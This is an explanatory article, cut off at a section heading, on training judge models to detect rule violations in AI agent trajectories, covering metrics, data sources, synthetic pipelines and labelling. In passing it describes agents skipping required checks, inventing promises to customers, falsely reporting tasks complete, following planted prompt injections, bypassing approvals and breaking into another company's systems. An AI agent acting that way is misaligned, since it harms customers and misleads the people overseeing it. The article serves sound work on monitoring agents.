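# Training judge models to evaluate AI agents, and the contamination risks of learning from agent outputs

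## What is a trained judge, and why train one?

A trained judge is a language model fine-tuned to evaluate the output of other models. The first ones, in 2023, compared pairs of chatbot answers. Evaluators now also train judges to assess the work of AI agents, usually to determine whether an agent broke a rule on the way to its result. Most of the training data for these judges also comes from agents. A judge needs examples from current agents to recognise how they go wrong, but learning from those examples can make its verdicts less independent of the models that produced them.

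An agent, in this sense, is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, usually by calling tools: functions that look up a record, send a message or move money. Its trajectory is the full record of one run, with the instructions, messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Take an invented shop whose written rules require the agent to confirm that the warehouse has received a returned item before it pays a refund. One run goes like this:

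1. A customer writes that she has sent back a kettle and would like her €40.
2. The agent looks up the order and gets the price and the date.
3. It opens the refund policy.
4. It issues a refund of €40, without calling the tool that shows whether the parcel has reached the warehouse.
5. It tells the customer that the money is on its way.

The parcel had in fact arrived that morning, the customer got the right amount, and the reply was true. But step 4 still broke the rule, so it was a violation, which is an action or a failure to act that breaks a stated rule or safety requirement.

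Evaluators differ on what makes an agent's run unsafe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a trajectory as unsafe if at least one executed action violates a criterion, and excludes actions that were only proposed or were blocked. In *RePolicy* (2026), the criterion for several of the judges also covers behaviour that the agent attempted, recommended or meaningfully facilitated, though a malicious request does not count against an agent that refuses it. So if an agent tries to delete a customer's account and a permission system stops it, the run is safe under the first definition but unsafe under the second.

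The quickest way to get a verdict on the kettle run is to paste it into a general model with an instruction to look for violations. A general model used this way is a prompted judge, whereas a trained judge has been trained for the job. A guard model is a trained judge that sorts content or trajectories into safe and unsafe. ShieldGemma-9B, one of the guard models in *RePolicy*, takes in the trajectory with a safety guideline, and its verdict comes from the scores it assigns to the words "Yes" and "No". A reward model produces a score that a developer uses to train another model, which learns to do more of whatever scores well. One network can fill more than one of these roles. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists reward modelling among the standard uses of judges.

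Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of examples of one task. A language model contains billions of numerical weights that determine how probable each next word is. The developer gives the model the kettle run and the desired output, such as "violation at step 4, no warehouse check", computes a training loss that measures how improbable the model made that output, and adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable. The formula for the loss varies between methods. After thousands of examples, the model produces such verdicts on runs that were not in the set. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu et al., 2024) describes three typical steps: collect instructions, responses and evaluations; fix a prompt template; and train the model to output the evaluation, sometimes with an explanation. The evaluations come from people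 or, more cheaply, from a teacher model, usually a larger model whose verdicts the judge learns to reproduce.

### Scoring the judge

Suppose an evaluator has 100 trajectories with reference labels, the verdicts that the evaluator treats as correct. Twenty contain a violation. The judge flags 24 of the 100.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 16 | 4 | 20 |
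| No violation | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the labels: (16 + 72) / 100 = 0.88.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 16 / 24 = 0.67.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of violations that the judge flags: 16 / 20 = 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of clean runs that the judge passes: 72 / 80 = 0.90.
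- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.73.

Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. A judge that passed every run would score 0.80 on this set without finding a single violation. Precision has the weakness that it depends on how common violations are. If only one run in twenty contained a violation, the judge in the table, with the same recall and specificity, would raise 40 correct flags and 95 false ones in 1,000 runs, and its precision would drop to 0.30.

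F1 can mislead just as badly when violations are common. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk in which a script handles every case correctly. An injector then adds exactly one fault to a copy of the run, so the labels are correct by construction. Of the 400 trajectories, 300 had a fault. A prompted judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of them, including all 100 clean ones, and still scored an F1 of 0.852. Its recall was 0.99 and its specificity was zero, so reporting those two measures together exposes the failure that F1 hides.

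### Why checking the final answer is not enough

The agent's last message about the kettle is the same one it would have sent after following the rule, so a judge that sees only the request and the reply can't tell whether the agent broke the rule. In four of Mohammadi's six fault types, the reply was identical, character for character, to the clean run's. A prompted 14B judge with only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those faults, depending on the type. But it wasn't detecting the faults, because it flagged the clean runs from which he made the faulty ones at exactly the same rate. When he gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

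Even with full access, the step-checking judge often missed another type of fault, an invented promise added to the reply, such as a cancelled subscription that appears nowhere in the records. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 attempts. These rates will not carry over to other settings, because they come from one small simulation with two local models, neither trained as a judge. The point about identical replies still applies elsewhere because it follows from logic.

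A program that checks the final state of the database does better than a judge that sees only the reply, but it would also pass the kettle run. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, scores agents largely in this way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs that τ-bench had counted as successes and found that between 27% and 78% of them, depending on the agent and the domain, contained a procedural failure. The upper figure deserves some caution because their test also disqualifies a run for leaving a customer's direct question unanswered, and because the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three agents assessed, though they did analyse 131 cases by hand. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) deals with the opposite failure, in which agents report that a task is complete but the environment doesn't show it.

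Ordinary code can do some of this work. A rule such as "no refund before a warehouse check" is easy to program. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent benchmark, has 125 forbidden-action rules, and a single match in the tool calls or server logs sets a run's safety score to zero. A plain prompted judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the benchmark's combination of code and model judgement detected. Code should probably check any rule that can be programmed, but many rules can't be. Mohammadi's rule checker caught every fault of four types but none of the other two, one of which was the invented promise, because none of its rules checked the text of the reply.

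People could in principle read every agent run, but it would take a long time. The main comparison in *Claw-Eval*, a single table of results, covers roughly 11,000 runs (300 tasks, up to 14 models, three attempts each). At ten minutes a run, reading them all would take over 1,800 hours. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton-led group that surveyed trends in agent evaluation, argue that evaluators have to scrutinise the whole trajectory, and report that they already struggle with the volume. Investigators of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, used other agents to search the records for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this method had its own limitations and biases. Chen and colleagues write that such tools themselves require evaluation.

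### The first trained judges

If a model has to read the agent's outputs, the obvious option is to prompt an existing one. Researchers had several reasons for training the early judges instead, and some of those reasons have held up better than others.

In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a judge to compare many versions of a model during development without sending data to an outside company or depending on one that could change its model unannounced. They collected pairs of answers from five small open models and had GPT-3.5 pick the better answer in each pair and give a reason. They discarded cases where GPT-3.5's choice changed when the answers were swapped, then fine-tuned LLaMA on the remaining 300,000 examples. On about 1,000 human-labelled test cases, the 7B version performed comparably to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, the test answers came from the same five models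 as the training answers.

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) widened the pool to 11 answering models and used GPT-4 as the teacher, which provided scores and explanations for 105,000 tasks. The trained judges, with 7B to 33B parameters, agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time. The paper compares this with human agreement on another benchmark, which had peaked at 82%. This comparison is strange because agreement with a teacher measures how well the student copied it.

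The third, *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023), addressed specialised criteria. A user supplies a scoring rubric ("is this formal enough to send to my boss?") and a reference answer, and the 13B judge gives feedback and a mark from 1 to 5. On 45 such rubrics, its marks correlated with human marks at 0.897, against 0.882 for GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the training set. It expanded 50 hand-made rubrics to 1,000, then produced the 20,000 instructions, the 100,000 answers and all the feedback.

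Cost was a large part of the case for training judges. Kim and colleagues put the cost of using GPT-4 to judge a family of models on 1,000 test items at over $2,000, while Zhu and colleagues could judge 5,000 answer pairs in three minutes with a trained judge on eight graphics processors. Speed still matters inside agent pipelines. But cheap general models now exist, and *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests four of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5, because frontier-size judges are impractical in those pipelines. A trained judge now has to be cheaper than these models, which is harder than being cheaper than GPT-4 was in 2023.

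Privacy remains a better reason to train a judge for anyone whose trajectories contain customer records, although running an untrained open model on one's own machines offers the same protection. The claim that a trained judge's behaviour stays fixed is only partly true. Its owner can freeze the weights, but when Mohammadi reran one prompt on one open model after updating its serving software, recall on the faults with unchanged replies fell from 34–76% to 20–26%.

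### What Huang and colleagues found

The early results came mostly from test sets that resembled the training data. Huang and colleagues tested the judges, along with Auto-J, a 13B judge from the same year, on each other's test sets and on some that none of them had been trained for. The figures are accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the range over four sets of trick questions, in which the wrong answer is more fluent or longer.

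| Judge | JudgeLM's test set | PandaLM's test set | Multi-turn chats | Trick questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 48.7 | 23.1–46.8 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 55.2 | 16.5–42.6 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 51.7 | 20.9–46.8 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 66.9 | 64.2–76.6 |

All of the trained judges scored below chance on the trick questions. Prometheus, which had been trained to grade single answers, scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test set when asked to choose between two answers, and 54.2% when it graded each separately and the higher grade won. JudgeLM and PandaLM also no longer followed instructions to reason before deciding, and kept using the output format they had been trained on.

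Huang and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning on one task with one template turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. Their best evidence is an experiment with DeBERTa, a much older kind of model about a twentieth of the size. Trained on JudgeLM's data, it scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, within about a point of JudgeLM itself. Its verdicts were also far closer to those of larger judges trained on the same data than to GPT-4's. GPT-4 had supplied the labels for JudgeLM's test set, which can only have raised its own score there, but it also leads on PandaLM's test, which people labelled.

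They still found a use for trained judges. When they sent GPT-4 the half of the cases on which JudgeLM was least confident and kept JudgeLM's verdicts on the rest, accuracy on JudgeLM's test reached 84.5%. GPT-4 alone was equally accurate but cost twice as much.

### What has changed since

In 2025, Singh and colleagues described fine-tuning as often preferred over prompting a frontier model, with better performance at smaller sizes and more resistance to common biases. Training methods have also moved on from copying a teacher's text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trains an 8B model that writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The model receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to supply explanations for it to copy. JudgeLM and PandaLM could not produce reasoning before the verdict when asked.

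Researchers have also trained judges to evaluate agents, and some are small. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports that its 4-billion-parameter judge outperformed Qwen3.5-397B, an open general model about a hundred times its size, at judging trajectory safety on the ATBench benchmark, and came close to GPT-5.2. These figures come from the judge's developers. A small judge trained for the CompliBench benchmark also beat larger models on some measures.

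The 2024 verdict therefore needs narrowing, because a trained judge can now match or beat a far larger general model on the task it trained for. If the task is to spot breaches of one company's refund rules, a task-specific classifier may be all the evaluator needs. But even a small change can make it a different task. Singh and colleagues found that judges lose accuracy on questions absent from their training, and that judges trained on older models' answers do worse on answers from newer, stronger models.

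That loss is one form of contamination, which covers any route by which a judge's training data makes its scores for an assessed agent misleading. There are four main routes:

- Overlap with test material: the trajectories that test the judge, or close copies of them, were already in its training data, so its measured accuracy is too high.
- Favour towards related models: the judge rates an agent too kindly because the two belong to one family, or because one of them learned from the other's outputs.
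- Inherited errors: whatever the teacher model or the labellers consistently got wrong, the judge learns as correct.
- Fit to particular agents: the judge picks up the habits of the agents in its training data as signs of good or bad conduct, and misjudges agents with different habits.

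## Where do the recorded agent runs come from?

How much these problems affect a judge depends first on where its training trajectories come from. Developers have four main sources: logs of agents already working for customers, recordings of agents on benchmark tasks, recordings of agents serving simulated customers, and whole trajectories that a language model writes from a plan, without running an agent or any tools.

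| Source | What it captures | What it misses | How common violations are | Whose outputs the judge learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of deployed agents | Real customers, live systems, unprompted mistakes | Other companies' agents; failures that have not happened yet | Probably rare if the agent works | The one or few models the company uses |
| Benchmark runs | Real decisions by an agent in a test environment | Ordinary users and untidy live systems | Depends on the tasks and on which runs the developer keeps | Often several model families |
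| Simulated conversations | Real decisions over many turns with a customer | Customers who behave unlike the simulator | Often high under strict rules | The agent's model and the model that plays the customer |
| Trajectories written to a plan | Any violation the developer can describe, however rare | Violations nobody listed; mistakes an agent makes by itself | The developer decides, often about half | The model that writes the data |

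The categories overlap. τ-bench, for instance, is a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer.

### Logs of deployed agents

Logs are the best evidence of how agents fail at a real job, but the failures are hard to find. Companies rarely publish how often their agents break rules. If it happens in one run out of 200, a developer who wants 1,000 violations would have to read about 200,000 runs. At ten minutes each, that would take over 33,000 hours. An existing judge could search the logs first, but then the new judge would learn only from violations the old one could find.

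Logs also cover a narrow range of agent behavior. If a shop runs its refund desk on one model and trains a judge on the logs, the judge will learn only that model's habits, which becomes a problem when the shop switches models.

Researchers seldom get customer logs. *AgentDoG* (2026), which introduced the predecessor of the AgentDoG 1.5 judge, describes real runs as expensive to obtain, hard to scale, and constrained by privacy and safety. Its two examples of real data, ASSEBench and Agent-SafetyBench, are safety benchmarks rather than customer logs.

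### Benchmark runs and simulated customers

In a benchmark run, the agent makes its own decisions in a situation someone else designed. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) comes with a dataset of 10,796 complete runs of AI-Q, an NVIDIA research agent that writes reports. Each file contains the inputs, outputs and tool interactions. The developers attacked the agent both with and without its defences, so the share of bad runs depends on how hard they attacked and can't be used to estimate how AI-Q behaves with ordinary users. The runs also all come from one workflow.

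Test environments can produce recorded agent runs in bulk. The dataset in *Safactory* (2026) has 10,496 runs, totaling 158,196 steps, by agents that operate a desktop computer. Some tasks exercise ordinary skills, and others expose the agent to phishing pages, malicious scripts or private information.

A developer can collect benchmark runs from several model families, which makes the judge less dependent on any one of them. But real runs also contain shortcuts. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, uses desktop runs in which successes typically take fewer steps than failures, so a judge could do well by counting steps. Its developers therefore included some long successes and short failures. For another group of tasks, they converted runs from different models to one template to limit the bias from each model's output style. They kept at most three successes and three failures per task.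 This makes the test balanced, but because the developers chose that balance, it doesn't show how often the agents fail.

*Trajectory Guard* (2026) trained an anomaly detector on benchmark trajectories in two formats, plain-language commands and structured tool calls, to keep the detector from overfitting to one style. It also created the anomalies from those trajectories instead of collecting real agent errors.

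In a simulated conversation, the agent is real, but a model plays the customer and the company's records are invented. Violations can be common even when nobody plants them, as Cao, Driouich and Thomas found on τ-bench. A developer who needs a particular violation can insert it, as Mohammadi did at his refund desk and as CompliBench does. The simulator limits what these conversations capture. If the simulated customer always supplies her order number when asked, the data will contain no examples of how the agent handles a customer who refuses.

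### How AgentDoG's developers wrote their data

Writing trajectories to a plan removes the search for violations altogether. The AgentDoG team, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, started from a taxonomy with three separate lists:

- The risk source is where the danger comes from. There are 8 categories, such as a malicious user, a corrupted tool result, or an instruction hidden in a web page that the agent reads (an indirect prompt injection).
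- The failure mode is what the agent does wrong. There are 14, such as acting without confirmation, skipping a required step or trusting a tool's output unchecked.
- The real-world harm is the consequence. There are 10, including financial loss, loss of privacy and physical harm.

Earlier taxonomies often put prompt injection and unauthorised access in one list, although the first is a cause and the second is something the agent does. Separate lists avoid this and give 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations for generating runs.

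The pipeline works as follows, with the kettle shop as an invented example.

1. **Sampling.** The pipeline draws one category from each list independently: say, a corrupted tool result, failure to validate tool output, and financial harm. It also decides now whether the run will end safely or unsafely, and picks candidate tools from a library of about 10,000.
2. **Planning.** A planner reasons in free text about a task into which this risk would fit. It then writes a structured plan with the task, the tools, the order of the steps and the exact point where the risk enters. For a safe run, the plan also specifies how the agent will defend itself.
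3. **Writing the trajectory.** Separate components write the customer's request, the agent's tool calls and replies, and the tools' results, one step at a time. A final component adds a summary of how the run turned out.
4. **Injecting the risk.** At the planned point, the component that writes tool results inserts something false or malicious. Here the order lookup returns "parcel received, refund approved" when the parcel is still in the post. In a safe run the agent checks with the warehouse, and in an unsafe run it pays. If the risk comes from the user, it goes into the opening request instead.
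5. **Checking quality.** Programs reject runs with missing turns, nonexistent tools or unreadable arguments. Rules and a language-model judge then check that the risk, the failure and the harm match the sampled categories. In an unsafe run, the agent's failure must be visible in the steps after the risk appears.

About 52% of the generated trajectories passed the checks. The developers say the dataset has over 100,000 trajectories, but it isn't clear whether they counted before or after the checks. If they counted before, roughly 52,000 remained.

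The definitions of the 10,000 tools come mainly from two public collections, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca. The tools cover a much wider range of tasks than the 114 that the team counted in R-Judge, an earlier benchmark. But a model wrote every result they return, so the judge never learns from the responses of real software.

Dataset size may matter less than the six-figure total suggests. *AgentDoG 1.5* used only about 1,000 training samples, selected with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changes what the trained model does.

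### What a plan leaves out

A dataset planned from a list of categories can cover violations that a company might see once in ten years, and each run comes already labeled. But the dataset won't cover categories missing from the list. Four months after the first AgentDoG, its successor's developers had to add categories for agents that work across many applications or edit code, including approval bypass and malicious content planted in a code repository.

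AgentDoG's checks also filter out some useful runs. They require an unsafe run to show a harmful outcome or a clear path to one. They would probably reject the original kettle run, in which the agent skipped the warehouse check, because the parcel had arrived anyway and the right customer got the right amount of money. Losing such runs is unfortunate, because a final-answer check misses broken procedures that happen to end well.

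Safe runs have a similar gap. In AgentDoG's plans, a safe run is one in which the agent detects a risk and deals with it. Most ordinary agent runs presumably contain no such risk, so a judge trained only on runs that do may wrongly flag clean logs.

### Learning the generator instead of the violation

The more basic weakness of planned data is that one generator writes both the safe and the unsafe runs, with the intended outcome given in advance. In *RePolicy*, a single model writes everything from the user's request to the tool results. AgentDoG's pipeline divides the work between components, but the one that writes the agent's responses still follows the planned outcome.

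Suppose the generator often has careful agents announce their caution, with lines such as "This message looks suspicious, so I will verify it first," but never has careless agents do so. A judge can then get most of its training labels right by looking for the announcement, without checking what the agent did. It may later flag a real agent that silently ignores a planted instruction, even though this is safe under AgentDoG's definition. It may also pass an agent that voices suspicion and then pays the refund anyway.

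The outcome summaries in AgentDoG's pipeline could cause a cruder version of the same problem. For an unsafe run, the summary explains how the attack succeeded, and the pipeline includes it in the trajectory. Anyone who copies this method should remove the summary before training, because it reveals the answer the judge is being trained to give.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by pairing safe and unsafe runs built from the same scenario, so the topic alone is a poor clue to the verdict. The benchmark comes from the same family of pipelines. Its 503 safe and 497 unsafe trajectories have hand-checked labels and were all generated with one model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. Paired runs can still differ in phrasing. Some safe variants also contain no risk for the agent to resist, so within those pairs a judge could identify the unsafe run by spotting the trap and ignoring the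 agent's response to it.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a judge learns more than the generator's habits. They generated 2,000 further trajectories, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-4B on them and tested it on R-Judge, which they describe as real agent records. Accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.6%, or about 37 more correct verdicts on 564 cases. This is decent evidence that the judge learned more than the generator's phrasing, which should not have helped it on records from elsewhere.

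Some of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format or the definition of "unsafe", which other labelled data might have taught just as well. The experiment didn't compare against such data. R-Judge is also a poor stand-in for a company's logs. *TRACE* (2026) describes it as a curated set with about half of its cases unsafe. Li and colleagues found that its records average about five turns, compared with nine in ATBench. They also warn against assuming that their synthetic trajectories have the same distribution as those of deployed agents.

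A more direct test would delete the violating step and its consequences from each unsafe run, delete the matching steps from the paired safe run, and ask the judge to tell the two apart. If the judge still could, it would be using something other than the violation.

### What keeps real logs out of training sets

The obvious remedy is to train on real logs, or at least to mix them in, but the first obstacle is personal data. A refund log contains names, addresses and purchases, and sometimes medical details that a customer gave to explain a missed delivery. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for using such data, and restricts its reuse for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for.

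Removing the personal details helps, but it can also remove evidence the judge needs. If a program replaces every address with the word "ADDRESS", a judge can no longer see that the agent sent one customer's address to another. Giving each detail its own made-up replacement, and using that replacement throughout, preserves more of this evidence.

Confidentiality is also a concern when a company runs agents for other businesses, because it holds those businesses' records as well as their customers' details. Sending the logs to an outside teacher model for labelling discloses them to the model's provider. OpenAI's services agreement for business customers, published in May 2025, makes the customer responsible for having all the rights and permissions needed to submit its inputs.

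The agent's messages and tool calls in a log are outputs of somebody's model, so the provider's terms may also restrict their use. OpenAI's agreement gives the customer ownership of outputs but forbids using them to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. It makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided that the customer doesn't distribute the models or offer them commercially to third parties. OpenAI's business terms contain the same ban.

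On a plain reading of the agreement, the kettle shop may train a guard model on the logs of its own OpenAI-based agent and use that model in-house. If the shop published or sold the model, it would lose the exception and would have to argue that the model doesn't compete with OpenAI, though the agreement doesn't define competing. A judge is also harder to describe as a classifier if it writes long critiques or if its scores are used to train other agents.

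Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the purpose for which a customer accesses the service, whereas OpenAI's restrict what the customer does with the outputs. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause that forbids customers to use their access "to build a competing product or service", including to train rival AI models, unless Anthropic approves. Anthropic's *k12 terms*, for schools, use the same wording. The clause has no exception for classifiers, so whether it covers a judge model depends on whether the judge counts as competing. A shop that used Claude to handle refunds and later reused the logs to train a judge arguably never accessed Claude for that purpose, but the argument is weaker for a shop that calls Claude to label 50,000 trajectories.

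Neither agreement mentions judges of agents by name, and providers revise their terms, so a developer has to check the version in force.

The providers handle more agent runs than anyone, but their customer agreements restrict their use of this data. OpenAI can't use business customers' content to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic's June 2025 terms, captured by ConductAtlas in May 2026, also bar it from training on customer content, although its service specific terms let customers opt in.

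Developers who run an open model on their own machines only need to check its licence, and no customer data is involved if the model writes the runs itself. This makes generated data the easy choice, even when the judge will evaluate agents that run on GPT or Claude. A judge trained this way may never have seen how those agents behave.

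## How are violations labelled, and how far can the labels be trusted?

A judge can't learn much about violations from a recorded run until a person or a program has labelled it. The label on the kettle run could just be "unsafe", or it could also point to step 4, where the agent paid without checking the warehouse, and name the refund rule. Each added detail gives the judge more to learn from, but is also something the labeller can get wrong.

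### The whole run, a turn or a step

*AgentDoG* labels whole trajectories and counts a trajectory as unsafe if any step is unsafe, even when the final reply is harmless. ATBench follows the same rule and has no labels for individual steps. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) labels every turn, meaning each message the agent sends to the customer. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) labels every step, meaning each message or tool call.

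Whole-run labels take the least work to produce, but they don't show which step was at fault. If a 40-step run is labelled only "unsafe", the judge may learn to react to something that merely tends to occur in bad runs. Step labels avoid this problem, and they also fit monitors that need verdicts on single steps, such as one that has to stop a payment before it goes through.

Small error rates in step verdicts add up over a run. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of clean steps, and the evaluator treats a run as unsafe if any step is flagged. If the errors are independent, the probability that a clean 50-step run has no flags is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so the evaluator wrongly treats about 39% of these runs as unsafe. To reduce that to 5%, the judge could wrongly flag only about one clean step in 1,000.

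Real errors are probably not independent. A judge that misreads a rule will tend to misread it each time the rule comes up in the same run, which concentrates the false flags in fewer runs. In the extreme case, where the judge flags either every step of a clean run or none, a 1% error rate per step would produce false flags in only 1% of clean runs. The evaluator has to measure the share of clean runs that are falsely flagged directly, because the error rate per step doesn't determine it.

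Missed violations have the opposite effect. A judge that catches each violation half the time will still flag 94% of the runs that contain four of them, again assuming independence, because it only has to catch one to flag the run. So a judge can be good at flagging runs and still be poor at finding the individual violations in them.

Omissions are hard to label at any level below the whole run. The kettle agent never called the warehouse tool, so there is no bad call to mark. The natural choice is the step where the omission became a breach, which here is the payment. But if the agent forgets to send a receipt, the only place to put the label is the end of the run. Two careful labellers who agree on what happened will mark different steps if they follow different conventions, so the instructions need to specify which step to mark.

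### Naming the rule

Identifying the kind of violation is harder than recognising that one occurred. Annotators label each unsafe trajectory in ATBench with one risk source (the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe), one failure mode (the dominant unsafe behaviour) and one harm (the main consequence). Li and colleagues had three graduate students label 50 unsafe trajectories independently. The students matched the final labels 84.7% of the time for risk source and the same for harm, but only 67.3% of the time for failure mode.

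If a false tool result leads an agent to pay a refund, the agent may have failed to validate the result, acted without confirmation and skipped a required step, all with one call. ATBench allows only one answer, so a judge with a low score on failure modes may have lost some marks on questions that people can't settle either. But the best model that Li and colleagues tested identified only 16.5% of failure modes correctly, so ambiguous categories can't fully explain the low scores.

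Five reviewers from the project also audited all 1,000 trajectories before release, with two reviewers for each and a third to settle disagreements. They changed only 5 of the safe/unsafe verdicts but made 165 changes to the detailed labels, across 129 unsafe trajectories (about a quarter of the unsafe set).

The reviewers saw the proposed verdict and checked whether the trajectory supported it. People tend to accept a plausible proposal, so the first figure can't be read as an error rate of 0.5%. The study with the three students covered only trajectories already labelled unsafe, so it is still unknown how often people would disagree about "safe" and "unsafe" if they labelled these runs from scratch.

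### Action or intent

Reviewers of difficult ATBench cases had to check that an unsafe verdict rested on observable evidence, not on intent alone. According to *AgentDoG*, this also removed false positives caused by an agent's limited capabilities. The rule makes labels easier to agree on, because reviewers can see, for example, that an agent called a refund tool, but may dispute its reasons.

Tool calls alone don't show whether a violation was deliberate, though. An agent that forgets the warehouse check and one that writes "I'll skip this, nobody will notice" make the same tool calls. For a shop that wants to know whether its rules are being followed, both runs should get the same label, but someone training a judge to detect deception needs to keep them apart. AgentDoG doesn't separate them cleanly either, because its definition of unsafe behaviour covers the agent's written reasoning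 as well as its tool calls.

*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents that operate computers, labels an answer a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify it through the environment, even if the answer is correct. The kettle run would fail under this rule, although the parcel had arrived. This is a sensible standard for judging conduct, because an agent that guesses correctly once will eventually guess wrong.

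### Experts, and how to measure their agreement

Developers usually check other labels against those from people who know the task. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected expert labels for 1,302 runs by web agents. On a subset labelled by two people, the labels agreed 89.3% of the time. Agreement reached 95.9% in *Emergence WebVoyager*, a revised web-agent benchmark with clearer guidelines for setting up tasks, handling failures and annotating. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the guidelines, but unclear instructions are an obvious cause of disagreement and are easy to fix.

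Developers can also raise agreement by dropping the hard cases. OSReward discards runs with blocked pages or frozen software, so that a failure reflects the agent and not the environment. It also discards trajectories with remaining quality problems instead of forcing a label. Both decisions make the benchmark cleaner, but a judge in use can't skip such runs, so it will probably be less accurate there than on the benchmark.

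Raw agreement, like accuracy, looks high whenever one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each label 100 runs.

| | B: violation | B: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: violation | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: clean | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 runs, which sounds good. But they agree on only 5 of the 15 runs in which at least one of them saw a violation. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept to their own rate of flagging:

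κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90. The expected agreement p_e is the chance that both say "violation" plus the chance that both say "clean", which is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had flagged 50 runs and they had still agreed on 90, p_e would be 0.5 and kappa 0.80.

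Yang and colleagues reported raw accuracy instead of kappa for the checks on their own pipeline, because one class was so common that a handful of disagreements would lower kappa considerably. That is correct, but the same imbalance inflates raw accuracy, so they replaced a figure that may look too low with one that may look too high. The simplest solution is to publish all four counts in the confusion matrix, from which readers can calculate either figure.

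Neither measure shows that the labels are correct. If both annotators misunderstand the refund policy in the same way, they will agree perfectly and kappa will be 1.

### Programs as labellers

Expert time is expensive, so developers look for substitutes. Lù and colleagues compared experts' verdicts with those of the programs that web benchmarks use to detect success. When a program reported a success, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the programs recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. The experts disagreed with more than 30% of the successes reported by the language-model judges.

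A program can mark a good run as a failure. In one data-analysis task in *Counsel*, the agent had to fill in a table of average purchase amounts, and the task didn't mention rounding. The agent wrote 400.75, and the program marked the result wrong because the stored answer was 400.7475035663338. A judge trained on this label would learn to penalise correct work.

These figures are for judging success. Programs should be better at detecting forbidden actions, because they only have to match one pattern rather than allow for every acceptable result, as a success check must.

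### Panels of models

ATBench's first release, with 500 trajectories, used a panel of models for most of the labelling and people for the disputed cases. *AgentDoG* describes the procedure:

1. The pipeline gives each generated trajectory a quality score from 1 to 5 and discards those below 3.
2. Four models from different developers (QwQ, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) read the full trajectory. Each gives a safe or unsafe verdict and one label for the risk source, the failure mode and the harm.
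3. The majority verdict becomes the label. People settle ties.
4. A trajectory counts as easy if all four models gave the same safe/unsafe verdict, and as hard otherwise. This put 273 in the easy group and 227 in the hard group.
5. People check a random 20% of the easy cases. Two experts, out of a group of ten, independently review every hard case, and a third decides if they disagree.

On 45% of the trajectories, at least one of the four strong models disagreed with the others about whether the agent had behaved safely. Sending these harder cases to human experts is a good use of their time, and the resulting labels are probably better than those in the rest of the benchmark.

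The easy labels depend mostly on the models' judgments. The annotators checked 20% of the 273 trajectories, about 55, and confirmed every label. If a dozen of the 273 labels were wrong, a random sample of that size would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. The check therefore rules out a large error rate but not a small one.

All four models can also agree on a wrong label that a spot check won't catch. The models and the people who check them follow the same instructions. If those instructions defined a violation as visible harm, all four models would pass the kettle run, and the annotator would confirm the label. Omissions are also likely to be missed, because a reader has to notice that something isn't there. Models from different companies can share this weakness, since they learned from much of the same text.

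In the easy group, the models agreed only on "safe" or "unsafe", and they may have chosen as many as four different failure modes. Unless the vote was tied, the most common choice stood, and no person automatically reviewed it. The auditors later changed many of the detailed labels in the larger release, so a developer should be wary of training on them unchecked.

### People who review a judge's flags

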